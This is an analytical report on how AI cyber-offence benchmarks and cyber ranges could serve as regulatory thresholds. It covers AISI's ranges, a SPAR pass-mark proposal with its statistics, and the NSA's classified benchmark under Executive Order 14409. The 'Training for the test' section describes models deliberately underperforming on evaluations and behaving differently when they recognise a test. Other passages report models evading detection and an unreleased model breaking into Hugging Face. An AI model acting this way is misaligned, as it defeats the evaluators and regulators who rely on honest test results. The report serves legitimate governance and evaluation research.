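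The two bodies' conclusions are compatible. AISI describes what the models can do, which may well be more than they did in the test. The NCSC describes the danger to organisations, which also depends on their defences. The NCSC helped design the range, so its interpretation is well informed but not fully independent.

Detection helps only if someone responds in time. If GPT-6.2 Astra attacked a company at 6 pm and took its median time on Zero Energy, it would finish at about 9:24 the next morning. A company that checks its alerts only during office hours would have little time to stop it. At the speed of its fastest run, the model would finish before midnight. The NCSC now advises organisations to install security updates on internet-facing systems within hours rather than days.

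### Why a range can overstate the danger

A model attacking an undefended range faces no consequences for careless or easily detected actions. AISI acknowledged in April that its ranges did not penalise models for actions that would trigger security alerts. On a monitored network, one such action could end the attack.

Even a small risk of detection at each step adds up over a long attack. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, and each step has an independent 5% chance of alerting a defender who then stops the attack. A model that always succeeds on the undefended range would finish only 19% of the time (0.95³² ≈ 0.19). If the risk per step were 1%, the same model would finish 72% of the time.

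Some evidence suggests that active defence makes attacks much less successful. *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, by Alias Robotics, reports that attackers' success fell to between 0% and 55% once an automated defender closed ports and changed rules during the attack. Alias Robotics promotes its own defensive software and did not test Astra, so the exact figures may not apply here.

Irregular's tests give a more direct reason for doubt. On its short exercises in simulated network attacks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 94%. On exercises in avoiding detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Astra, which solved Zero Energy every time, was thus hardly better at avoiding detection than Sol, which never solved it. Most of the improvement on the range may therefore come from skills other than avoiding detection, which Astra would need against an alert security team.

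Real-world attacks have not yet risen as much as the test scores. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that in November officials had not seen exploitation increase in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws. The head of the NCSC still warned of a possible unprecedented rise in incidents within months. The lag may reflect good defence, restricted access to the best models, or the time attackers need to adopt new tools.

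### Why a range can understate it

A range can also understate a model's ability, because testers run the model with one budget, one set of tools and one set of instructions. AISI expected Mythos Preview to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens. It also notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompts, so Sol's result of zero shows only that it failed under the conditions tested.

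Better tools can also raise scores. Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. Constantin (2026) reports in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* that a cheap harness then closed the gap between the models. Booz Allen concludes that testing a model in isolation "materially understates the risk", and that the danger comes from the whole system of model, harness, tools and autonomy. The firm sells security services, but its argument is strong because the harness changed the result without any change to the models.

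A success rate describes only one attempt, but an attacker can also try many targets. With the 19% chance from the earlier example, an attacker who tried ten similar companies would have an 88% chance of breaking into at least one. A criminal who doesn't care which company pays could therefore profit from a model that usually fails.

These two errors won't necessarily cancel out, because the size of the first depends on the defender and the size of the second depends on the attacker's budget and tools. A pass mark on an undefended range could therefore be too strict for a model that security teams would easily catch, and too lenient for one that needs only a better harness to succeed. AISI could measure the first error by adding defenders, and the second by repeating runs with larger budgets and different harnesses. Both would make each test more expensive.

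### How long each test stayed informative

AISI divides its CTFs into four levels and gives models up to 50 million tokens on the two hardest. Before April 2025, no model could complete a task at the top level, expert. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. In a later comparison reported by gentic.news, Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, GPT-5.5 71.4% and GPT-5.4 52.4%. The expert tasks still separated GPT-5.4 from the other two models, but those two scored almost the same.

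Cybench, a public set of 40 CTF tasks from past competitions, became saturated sooner. When it appeared in August 2024, the best model solved fewer than a fifth of them. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could solve nearly all of them when allowed repeated attempts, but it could not finish The Last Ones. Contamination may explain some of the improvement, since solutions to past competition tasks often appear online.

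| Test | Early result | Later result | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Under 20% in August 2024 | Nearly 100% in February 2026 | About 18 months |
| AISI's expert CTFs | No completed task before April 2025 | 73% in April 2026 | About 12 months, not yet saturated |
| The Last Ones | 1.7 of 32 steps by GPT-4o, from August 2024 | First complete runs in April 2026 | About 20 months |
| Zero Energy | Solved on first use in 2026 | – | None for the best models |

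These periods are not strictly comparable, because The Last Ones still distinguished between strong models after the first complete runs. They also do not show that ranges always last longer than CTFs, since ranges vary in difficulty. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved half of a different set of cyber ranges about six months before any model finished The Last Ones.

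Part of Zero Energy's problem was the time it took to build. AISI estimates that the length of tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, so designers of a range that takes five months to build have to aim for future models that can handle tasks about twice as long as current models can.

Zero Energy still clearly distinguished GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, from GPT-6 Astra, released in early September, but the success rate jumped from zero to 100%. A regulator tracking only complete solutions would have had no warning from Sol's result that the next model would succeed every time.

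Two models now solve the range in every completed run, but AISI can still compare them by time and cost. By those measures, GPT-6.2 Astra is clearly better than GPT-6 Astra. A threshold could also be based on cost or, preferably, on the number of tokens used, which price cuts don't affect.

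## A proposal for one pass mark on a cyber range for all companies

In July 2026, researchers in the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) proposed a minimum cyber threshold for every AI company. A model would need enhanced safeguards once the rate at which it fully completes The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step cyber range simulating a company network, is "distinguishable from zero". This absolute threshold is a trigger for safeguards rather than a red line, because the company could still release the model with them in place.

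The researchers support a common minimum with an example from April 2026. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High under its own framework and added safeguards, including an access programme for trusted users. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, but Anthropic's published policy has no cyber threshold, so the result didn't oblige the company to take precautions, though it may have taken them anyway. Under the proposed rule, both models would have needed enhanced safeguards.

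### The conditions of the test

Each attempt gets a budget of 100 million tokens, which the researchers treat as part of the threshold, since a larger budget could turn a failure into a success. They also want a fixed harness. Testers must register the number of attempts in advance, so that nobody can stop early or add attempts after seeing the results. The researchers don't say how many attempts there should be.

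The proposal chose The Last Ones using three criteria: a test should not be saturated, other groups should have validated it, and it should measure something close to real risk. It rejected Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks, because the best models already scored about 93%. It kept CyberGym, a set of 1,507 real software flaws, as a possible second measure because the best published result was only about 20%. But GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on a subset of CyberGym with OpenAI's own harness. Newer models and different tasks probably explain part of that gap, but it still shows why a shared threshold has to specify the tasks and the harness.

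The researchers considered setting the threshold at a percentage, such as a 5% completion rate, but preferred the first completion. No model released before 2026 had finished the range, so they regard the first success as a real change in what AI can do. They also think a yes-or-no boundary is harder to dispute than a percentage.

The first completion is only the lowest of three levels. The second is finding unknown flaws without help, and the third is carrying out whole intrusions against hardened targets. The researchers think AI has already reached the second level for open-source software, because one automated system found 203 confirmed zero-days. But they give no pass mark for either of the higher levels.

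### One success is always enough

The rule uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact method for estimating a success rate from a small number of attempts. The threshold fires when the lower end of the interval is above zero. For a 95% interval, the lower end is the true rate at which a result at least this good would occur only 2.5% of the time. If a model succeeds once in n attempts, the lower end p satisfies

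**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.975^(1/n)**

With one success in ten attempts, p is about 0.0025, and with one in 1,000 it is about 0.000025. It stays above zero for any number of attempts and any stricter confidence level. With no successes, the lower end is zero by definition, so the rule is equivalent to "at least one success". This isn't a fault in the Clopper–Pearson method. A model with a true rate of exactly zero could never finish, so a single completion proves that the rate is higher.

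The researchers added the interval to keep the verdict from "turning on a single noisy draw", but it doesn't prevent this. In the same month, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, so it would have crossed the threshold. If its true success rate is 10%, a second set of ten attempts would have had a 35% chance of producing no completions (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), which would have left the same model below the threshold.

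It is also a mistake to treat zero completions in ten attempts as proof that a model can't finish. The 95% interval for the true success rate runs up to about 31%, the rate at which ten straight failures would still happen 2.5% of the time. The proposal lists Claude Opus 4.6 as having a success rate below 5% after 0 completions in 10 attempts, but ten attempts can't establish a bound that low. It gives the same figure for Claude Opus 4.5 after 0 completions in 15 attempts, a result compatible with a true rate of up to about 22%.

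To rule out a rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, a tester needs 59 failures in a row (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). The number of attempts therefore matters a great deal, as the chance of crossing the threshold shows:

| True completion rate | Chance of crossing with 10 attempts | Chance of crossing with 59 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 45% |
| 5% | 40% | 95% |
| 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% |

Suppose two companies have equally capable models that finish the range in 5% of attempts. If one company registers ten attempts and the other 59, the first will probably avoid the safeguard requirement and the second almost certainly won't, even though both followed the rule. For the threshold to be the same for everyone, the number of attempts has to be the same.

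A simple fix is to require the lower end of the interval to exceed a rate above zero, such as 5%. With ten attempts, a model would then need three completions, because the lower end is 2.5% for two completions and 6.7% for three. Kimi K3 would fall below this threshold. Mythos Preview would cross it with either of its published results, 3 or 6 out of 10. GPT-5.5 would cross it with the 3 out of 10 that AISI reports but not with the 2 out of 10 in OpenAI's system card.

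The repaired rule protects against a lucky run, but with only ten attempts it too often misses models it should catch. A model with a true rate of 20% would get fewer than three completions about two thirds of the time. With 59 attempts, the pass mark would be eight completions, and the same model would reach it more than 90% of the time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a run with 100 million tokens at roughly $85 for Opus 4.6, so 59 runs would cost only about $5,000.

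The researchers objected to a percentage because somebody would have to defend it. That is true, but somebody also has to choose the number of attempts, and that choice implicitly sets a percentage.

A regulator would also have to decide when to repeat the test. Mythos Preview went from 3 completions to 6 between two checkpoints, and AISI warns that large jumps in capability don't always come with a new release. A company that tested a model only at launch could miss a later version's first success.

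### The expected-harm model

The researchers also estimated how much damage a model at Mythos Preview's level could do, and this calculation is relative, because it compares a world with the model to one without it. For each of ten types of attack, the added harm per year is

**q × N × P × D**

where N is the number of attempts without the model, q is the number of extra attempts as a share of N, P is the chance that an extra attempt succeeds, and D is the damage from each success.

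For ransomware and similar attacks on large companies, the researchers assume 50,000 attempts a year without the model. Half succeed, costing $4 million each, so the baseline loss is $100 billion. They then assume the model adds 10% more attempts, or 5,000, of which 60% succeed, resulting in 3,000 more successful attacks and $12 billion of added harm. The calculation keeps existing attackers' success rate at 50%. If that rate also rose to 60%, the loss would grow by another $20 billion.

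Added up over all ten types, public access to the model causes $67.9 billion of extra harm a year. The researchers compare this with $1 billion, a figure from SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. To stay under it, the company would have to cut exposure, meaning how much of the danger attackers can actually get at, to

**$1 billion / $67.9 billion ≈ 1.5%**

of what it is with public access. For a limit of $500 million, the figure is 0.74%. In other words, vetting, monitoring, refusals and protection against theft would together have to remove about 98.5% of the expected harm.

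The same model can therefore be far above the limit or well below it, depending on how the company releases it:

| Type of release | Assumed exposure (public access = 1) | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
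| Inside the company only | Almost 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The middle column consists entirely of the researchers' assumptions, as they acknowledge. The figure for vetted access is under $1 billion because they assumed that vetting would exclude nearly all low-skilled criminals and most of the stronger attackers. They describe the 1.5% as a target for auditors and don't claim that any existing scheme meets it.

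Most of the other inputs are assumptions too. The researchers took their figure of $500 billion for the yearly cost of cybercrime from outside estimates, then divided it among the ten types of attack. They also chose the number of extra attempts and most of the success rates. The $500 billion figure is uncertain by a factor of about ten. If cybercrime costs $100 billion a year, the permitted exposure rises to 7.4%, and if it costs $1 trillion, it falls to 0.7%.

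The $1 billion limit is also not directly comparable to the $67.9 billion figure, because in SB 53 it refers to the damage from one incident, whereas the $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. The model also doesn't account for defenders' own use of AI. If better defences cancelled 75% of the added harm from the more common crimes, the total would drop to $30.7 billion, still far above the limit.

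The 60% success rate is probably the most doubtful input. It comes directly from Mythos Preview's 6 successes in 10 attempts on The Last Ones, a range with no defenders, but the researchers apply it to attacks on real companies. They also tried multiplying the chances of success at each stage of an attack, using values for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, and got 8.4%, about a seventh of the first figure. They don't resolve the disagreement.

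Using 8.4% would make little difference to the result. It would lower the total only to about $52 billion and raise the permitted exposure to 1.9%, because 73% of the added harm comes from phishing, ordinary malware, email fraud and ransomware against small firms, none of which the range measures. By the researchers' figures, a model that never finished The Last Ones would still add $49.9 billion of harm a year, about 50 times the limit.

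So the harm model supports strict controls on public access to strong models in general, but it gives no particular reason to put the threshold at the first completion. The researchers say the threshold would still hold if the dollar figures changed. That seems right, but then the main reason for the threshold is that no earlier model had finished the range.

### An earlier line, on Cybench

Shanghai AI Laboratory had already tried a fixed number in July 2025. Its paper *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* set the yellow line for AI that assists human hackers at a "safety score" of 0.6 on Cybench. The safety score is 1 minus the share of the 40 tasks that the model solves. A score of 0.6 means 16 solved tasks, so a model crosses the line when it solves 17. It then needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. The laboratory set no number for its red line because it considered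 existing benchmarks too unrealistic and wanted security experts to make the final judgement.

The best model at the time, DeepSeek-R1, solved 10 of the 40 tasks, which gave it a safety score of 0.75. Each model had one run per task, with three chances to submit the flag and a limit of 30 messages. Even strong models often ran out of messages on the harder tasks.

Other models passed the 40% mark within about three months. TakeoverBench, a website that tracks dangerous capabilities, lists Claude Opus 4.1 at 38% in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 55% at the end of September, which would give them safety scores of 0.62 and 0.45. According to *Cybench*, a page of notes on Anthropic's test results, Opus 4.5 later reached 89% and both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview reached 100%, on a subset of 35 tasks. A 100% result gives a safety score of zero, the lowest possible, so the test can't measure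 any improvement beyond Opus 4.6.

These results came from different set-ups, so they don't prove that each model would have crossed the line under the Shanghai laboratory's 30-message limit. The difference hardly matters for the later models, because their margin is so large, but it might matter for Sonnet 4.5. The laboratory included Sonnet 4.5 in the February 2026 version of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, but the section on Cybench describes the results only in words.

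The scoring method also matters. *CT0* (2026), a report on a small cybersecurity model, gives Cybench results under two methods. When models had three attempts at each whole task and up to 300 interactions per attempt, GPT-5.5 solved 27 of 33. When models had one attempt at each of 171 guided subtasks, with a small budget, the strongest model scored 56.1%. The second method makes the benchmark useful again for comparing models, but a line at 0.6 would no longer mean what the Shanghai laboratory intended.

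The SPAR proposal avoids this problem by fixing the budget and harness, and that is a clear improvement. It doesn't avoid saturation.

### Comparability, and what happens when many models pass

Outsiders can check a common pass mark, which is its main advantage. An evaluator doesn't need to interpret "material" or "hardened", and two companies can't reach opposite verdicts by choosing different baselines. A common test can also work across borders, as it did in the Kimi K3 evaluation, where British and American government testers ran a Chinese model on the same range as its American competitors, with the same token limit.

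Checking the safeguards is harder because an auditor would need private data on how often vetting fails, how often users get around the monitoring and how well the company protects the model from theft. The researchers concede that no existing body can enforce a shared minimum. SB 53, for instance, penalises a company for breaking its own framework but not for falling short of a common standard.

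The proposed trigger would also work differently for open-weight models. AISI and its American counterpart published their results on Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to release the weights. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later released them. AISI points out that monitoring, filters and user bans all require control over access, and that users can often train away refusals. If no safeguard stays effective after release, a rule that demands effective safeguards amounts to a ban on releasing the weights, so the pass mark that serves as a trigger for OpenAI would be close to a red line for Moonshot.

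That would be a severe consequence for one success in ten, especially as Kimi K3 was much weaker than the leading models. UK AISI / CAISI found that it reached step 17 of the range on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. On ExploitBench, the public test of browser flaws, Kimi K3 ran code of its choice in none of the 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. A rule based only on whether a model has ever finished the range puts all of them in the same category.

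By then, four publicly released closed models had also finished the range, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts. An average of 28.5 steps is 89% of the range, close to the 93% at which the SPAR researchers had rejected Cybench as saturated. Scores this close to the maximum can hide differences between models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, but that many of the benchmarks first used to compare them were too close to saturation to show it.

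The lowest threshold is still useful after many models have passed it. If a model that could finish The Last Ones was dangerous enough to require safeguards in April, it doesn't become safe because ten other models can do the same, and a fixed minimum holds careless newcomers to the same standard. But regulators can no longer use that threshold to identify which models need the closest attention, or when a company should do more than the minimum.

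The higher rungs are supposed to do that. The AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.6 Sol never completed Zero Energy, the harder range, while two later models completed it on every attempt. Zero Energy would be a natural test for the top rung, but the SPAR researchers would still have to choose a pass mark, a token budget and a number of attempts, and the two later models already meet any pass mark they could set.

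## The classified cyber benchmark in United States Executive Order 14409

The United States government has also ordered a common but secret cyber threshold for AI companies. President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, gave several agencies 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for models' advanced cyber capabilities. The agencies also had to choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the codebreaking and electronic intelligence agency, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials.

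The order doesn't make clear whether the Director determines the threshold, the verdict on each model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) assumes both, and objects that no outside expert could catch the Director's errors. If the Director does determine both, he or she could see a model's score S before setting the pass mark K. If a model scored 14, choosing a pass mark of 13 or 15 would decide the result, and nobody outside the government could check when the Director made that choice. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

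### What follows for developers

The order also told the agencies to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask the government whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and help choose "trusted partners" that will get the model early. The government can have access for up to 30 days before the model is released to those partners. If a company planned a public launch on 1 October and gave its partners the model on 1 September, the government's access could begin on 2 August.

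Two disclaimers limit the order's legal effect. Nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The order also creates no right enforceable against the government, so a company can't rely on it to challenge a designation. On paper, crossing the threshold leads only to an invitation, so it is milder than the triggers in company frameworks.

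Breaking Defense (2026) points out that the designation itself is not voluntary. The NSA assesses models whether or not their developers join the programme, and it shares the results only "as appropriate", so a developer might never learn that its model is covered. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, complained that companies cannot see or contest the benchmark.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies the opposite weakness, that the programme could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow, or if 30 days were too short to find the risks.

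### Is the threshold absolute or relative?

The order's wording suggests an absolute threshold, a level of cyber capability that a model either reaches or doesn't. But the framework reportedly adds a comparison with other models. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), people briefed on the framework said that it defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but that neither "state of the art" nor "national security risk" was clearly defined.

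If "state of the art" means roughly as good as the best models available, the baseline rises as models improve. A state-of-the-art rule could therefore have covered Mythos Preview in April, when it became the first model to finish The Last Ones, and stopped covering it by December, when two OpenAI models could solve Zero Energy. Yet Mythos Preview could still attack the same networks as in April. Such a rule also differs from an uplift threshold because it compares models with each other instead of measuring how much a model helps an attacker.

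The framework excludes open models and reportedly says that nothing in it should restrict them after release. The Chinese model Kimi K3, for instance, would fall outside it whatever its score. Nolan (2026) notes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the exclusion leaves the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most without oversight. The exclusion also doesn't clearly help American open-weight developers, because some of them fear that customers will prefer closed models with apparent government approval.

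### From June to December

The government restricted models before the benchmark was due. On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's newer Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6.

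On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Staff from more than ten companies reviewed it at the White House the next day. 高 (2026) reports in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* that participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, so some details may have been undecided.

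The known details come from people briefed on the framework. A model under review must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and the company's own employees have limited access. The government asked for models close to their public release, not early versions. Testing near release makes the results more relevant to the product, but it leaves less time to change the model and doesn't address risks from earlier use inside the company. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, for instance, was unreleased.

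Officials have kept the framework's text from the public. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what was still unknown, including which models the framework covers and whether companies may share models with foreign governments.

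Meanwhile, the NSA's role grew. Its deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all the models" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). On 6 December, VandeHei wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and likened the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime (VandeHei, 2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*). He doesn't name the models or the legal power the administration used.

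The same article reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work, though it is unclear whether all of them did. Such progress need not raise a model's score on a cyber range, so a hacking benchmark might never have prompted the request. A developer that knew only that the NSA tests "advanced cyber capabilities" could not tell whether those include codebreaking.

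### The argument that it is a licence

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice, because it decides the standards, who gets early access and when the public may use a model. On this view, the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, which explains why OpenAI accepted a limited launch it didn't want.

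Critics on the right came to a similar conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order an involuntary preapproval regime in all but name. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan the arrangement was "de facto" licensing behind closed doors. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University whom 高 quotes, prefers the term "soft compliance" but thinks companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a national security risk.

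The administration answers by pointing to the order's own disclaimer. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) likewise describes the programme as an "early look" at powerful models. An official told Axios that the government need not broadcast a document merely because it is unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The benchmark and the threshold are classified, but the order doesn't classify the framework.

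Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have made the scheme mandatory without a statute, and the order cites none. But export controls are a separate power, so the government could still put pressure on Anthropic without relying on the order.

The critics seem right about how the government handled GPT-5.6. OpenAI planned an open launch, limited it at the government's request and widened it after approval, which is close to how a licence works. The evidence about the benchmark is much weaker. It was not due until 1 August, and no public source links a score on it to any decision since then. Officials may be judging models case by case, whether or not they have a threshold.

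*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, is more favourable. It argues that a workable mandatory system would need a government test that can detect when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, so the order may have laid the groundwork for such a system despite its disclaimer.

### Proposals for public evidence

The Federation of American Scientists proposes keeping the tests classified but adding outside assessors. The Pentagon would choose them from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for funding. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The outside review could catch a faulty test, but it would take time, and the public would still not know the threshold. The Federation also wants the National Institute of Standards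 and Technology (NIST) to publish criteria for trusted partners, because early access to a strong model is valuable and outsiders cannot check who deserves it.

Others want more openness. Five Democratic senators asked the White House for its assessment criteria, 高 reports. A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked for the whole framework, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency in charge. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, but with mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress.

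The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, is a civilian US body that already tests models. Its agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments, according to NIST (2026). In its *CAISI Letter* (2026), the Office of Senator Budd asked about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings. CAISI and AISI published their results on Kimi K3 in July, so publication did not stop completely, at least for a Chinese model.

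At the end of September, six of the companies signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and independent audits. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcement. On 3 December, the six agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the audits themselves have no deadline. The commitments concern companies' control over their models, so an audit might not cover the NSA's threshold.

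### What a legal measure requires

A test score becomes a legal measure when a duty, ban or penalty depends on it. A company can tolerate an unreliable test if the only consequence is an invitation to talk. It has a much stronger claim to a fair test if a bad result keeps its product off the market. Six requirements seem reasonable in that case, and neither CTFs nor cyber ranges meet all of them easily:

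| Requirement | CTF set | Cyber range | The order's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of what the rule covers | Easy to describe by type and number of puzzles | Needs a description of the network, starting access and goal | The threshold is secret |
| Repeatable results | Good with many puzzles | Weaker with one network and few attempts | Unknown |
| Named version and budget | Easy to fix | Possible, but testers must preserve the whole network | Unknown |
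| Right to contest | Easy to rerun a stored puzzle | Needs full logs and a working copy of the range | The order creates none |
| Resistance to training for the test | Poor once the answers are public | Better while the range is private | Good if the secret holds |
| Procedure for replacing old tests | New puzzles are fairly cheap | A new range can take months | The order says only to "maintain" the process |

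A developer should be able to work out whether a rule will apply to its model before it pays for an expensive training run. A published absolute threshold allows this because the developer can run a similar test as the model improves. A frozen baseline allows it too. With a rolling baseline, even a fully public rule gives poor notice, because a competitor's release can suddenly change whether the rule applies.

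Test results are more repeatable when laboratories make more attempts. Suppose a law covers any model that completes a cyber range in at least half of its attempts, and one model has a true completion rate of 60%. If two laboratories make ten attempts each, they will disagree about whether the law covers the model about 28% of the time. With 100 attempts each, this falls to about 3%. At AISI's rough cost of $85 per run for Claude Opus 4.6, 100 attempts would cost $8,500, which is little compared with the cost of delaying a product.

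CTF scores vary less between runs than range results because they average over many puzzles. If a model solves 60% of 100 puzzles on average, and the attempts are independent, its score typically varies by no more than about 5 percentage points from chance alone. With ten attempts at a range and the same average success rate, the variation is about 15 points.

The law must also specify the token budget, the harness and the exact version of the test. A rule that named only "Zero Energy", for instance, would be ambiguous because AISI plans to change the starting points in the next version.

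The order includes no way for companies or outsiders to appeal a test result. A company might argue that the test range was faulty, that a grader miscounted, or that its model succeeded only once by luck. To make that case, it would need the logs, a second test by someone else, and a body with the power to overturn the result. Outsiders may have the opposite complaint, that a dangerous model escaped designation, but they can't contest a result they never see.

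### Training for the test

Companies usually want high benchmark scores, but they have a reason to want low ones when crossing a threshold brings duties or delays. A company that knew the tasks could train its model to fail them while keeping the same skills on other targets. Contamination, where test tasks leak into the training data, could instead push a model over the threshold by mistake. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

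Private tests help with both problems. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes a new NIST programme that uses data hidden from developers to reduce contamination. The programme starts with image analysis, not hacking, but testers could also keep CTF puzzles private. A cyber range is harder to keep secret for long, because every test exposes the same network to a developer's model, and a developer that receives the logs can learn the attack route.

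### Replacing a test without moving the line

When models saturate a test, the regulator needs a new one with an equivalent pass mark. One method uses a reference model that scores exactly at the old pass mark:

**If S_old(reference) = K_old, then K_new = S_new(reference)**

Suppose the pass mark on the old range is 12 of 20 steps, and the reference model completes 12. If the same model completes 7 of 30 steps on a new range, the new pass mark is 7. An open-weight model would be the best reference, because no company could later withdraw it.

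The method fails if the new test is too hard. GPT-5.6 Sol never completed Zero Energy, so a regulator that used Sol as its reference and counted only complete runs would get a new pass mark of zero, which every model would meet. Testers would need a range of intermediate difficulty or some credit for partial progress. The two tests must also measure similar skills. For example, a range with active defenders might reward stealth, which the old range did not test, so the same model could rank quite differently.

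### Secrecy against notice

The NSA has good reasons to hide its tasks. Developers who knew the tasks could train models for them, and some tasks may depend on unknown flaws or on the agency's own methods. Detailed results could also show a foreign intelligence service which models are most worth stealing. VandeHei reports that officials feared China might steal the companies' work on encryption.

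The government can keep the tasks secret and still publish the rule. It could announce that the threshold applies to complete intrusions on a certain kind of network, with 100 million tokens per attempt, 100 attempts and a 50% pass mark, and keep the test networks private. It could also publish old tests after replacing them, so that outsiders could judge whether they had been fair. Candidates for professional exams similarly know the syllabus and the pass mark but not the questions.

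Under this compromise, a company that knows the pass mark can aim for a score just below it. It can do this by limiting the model's real ability, which is the rule's purpose, or by making the model underperform on the test. Deliberate underperformance is a serious problem, but the tester can reduce it by using unfamiliar tasks and examining how the model failed.

Secrecy about the rule itself is much harder to justify, because it does little to stop a model from memorising answers and leaves companies unsure of their obligations. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* makes this complaint about the June restrictions, which came with little warning and under criteria the public had never seen. Partial disclosure also favours the companies invited to the August meeting, since a small developer that wasn't invited has to plan its next model without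 information that its largest competitors have.

### California and the European Union

California and the EU avoid secret thresholds by having companies write their own. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. In the EU, companies can sign a code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to define measurable tiers of risk based on their models' capabilities, and cyber offence is one of the risks they must consider.

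| System | Who sets the cyber threshold? | Who applies it? | What can outsiders see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | US agencies, led by the NSA | The NSA's Director | The order, but not the test or threshold |
| SB 53 | Each company | Each company | The company's published framework |
| EU code of practice | Each company | Each company, with supervision by the EU's AI Office | Mainly summaries, with fuller documents for the AI Office |

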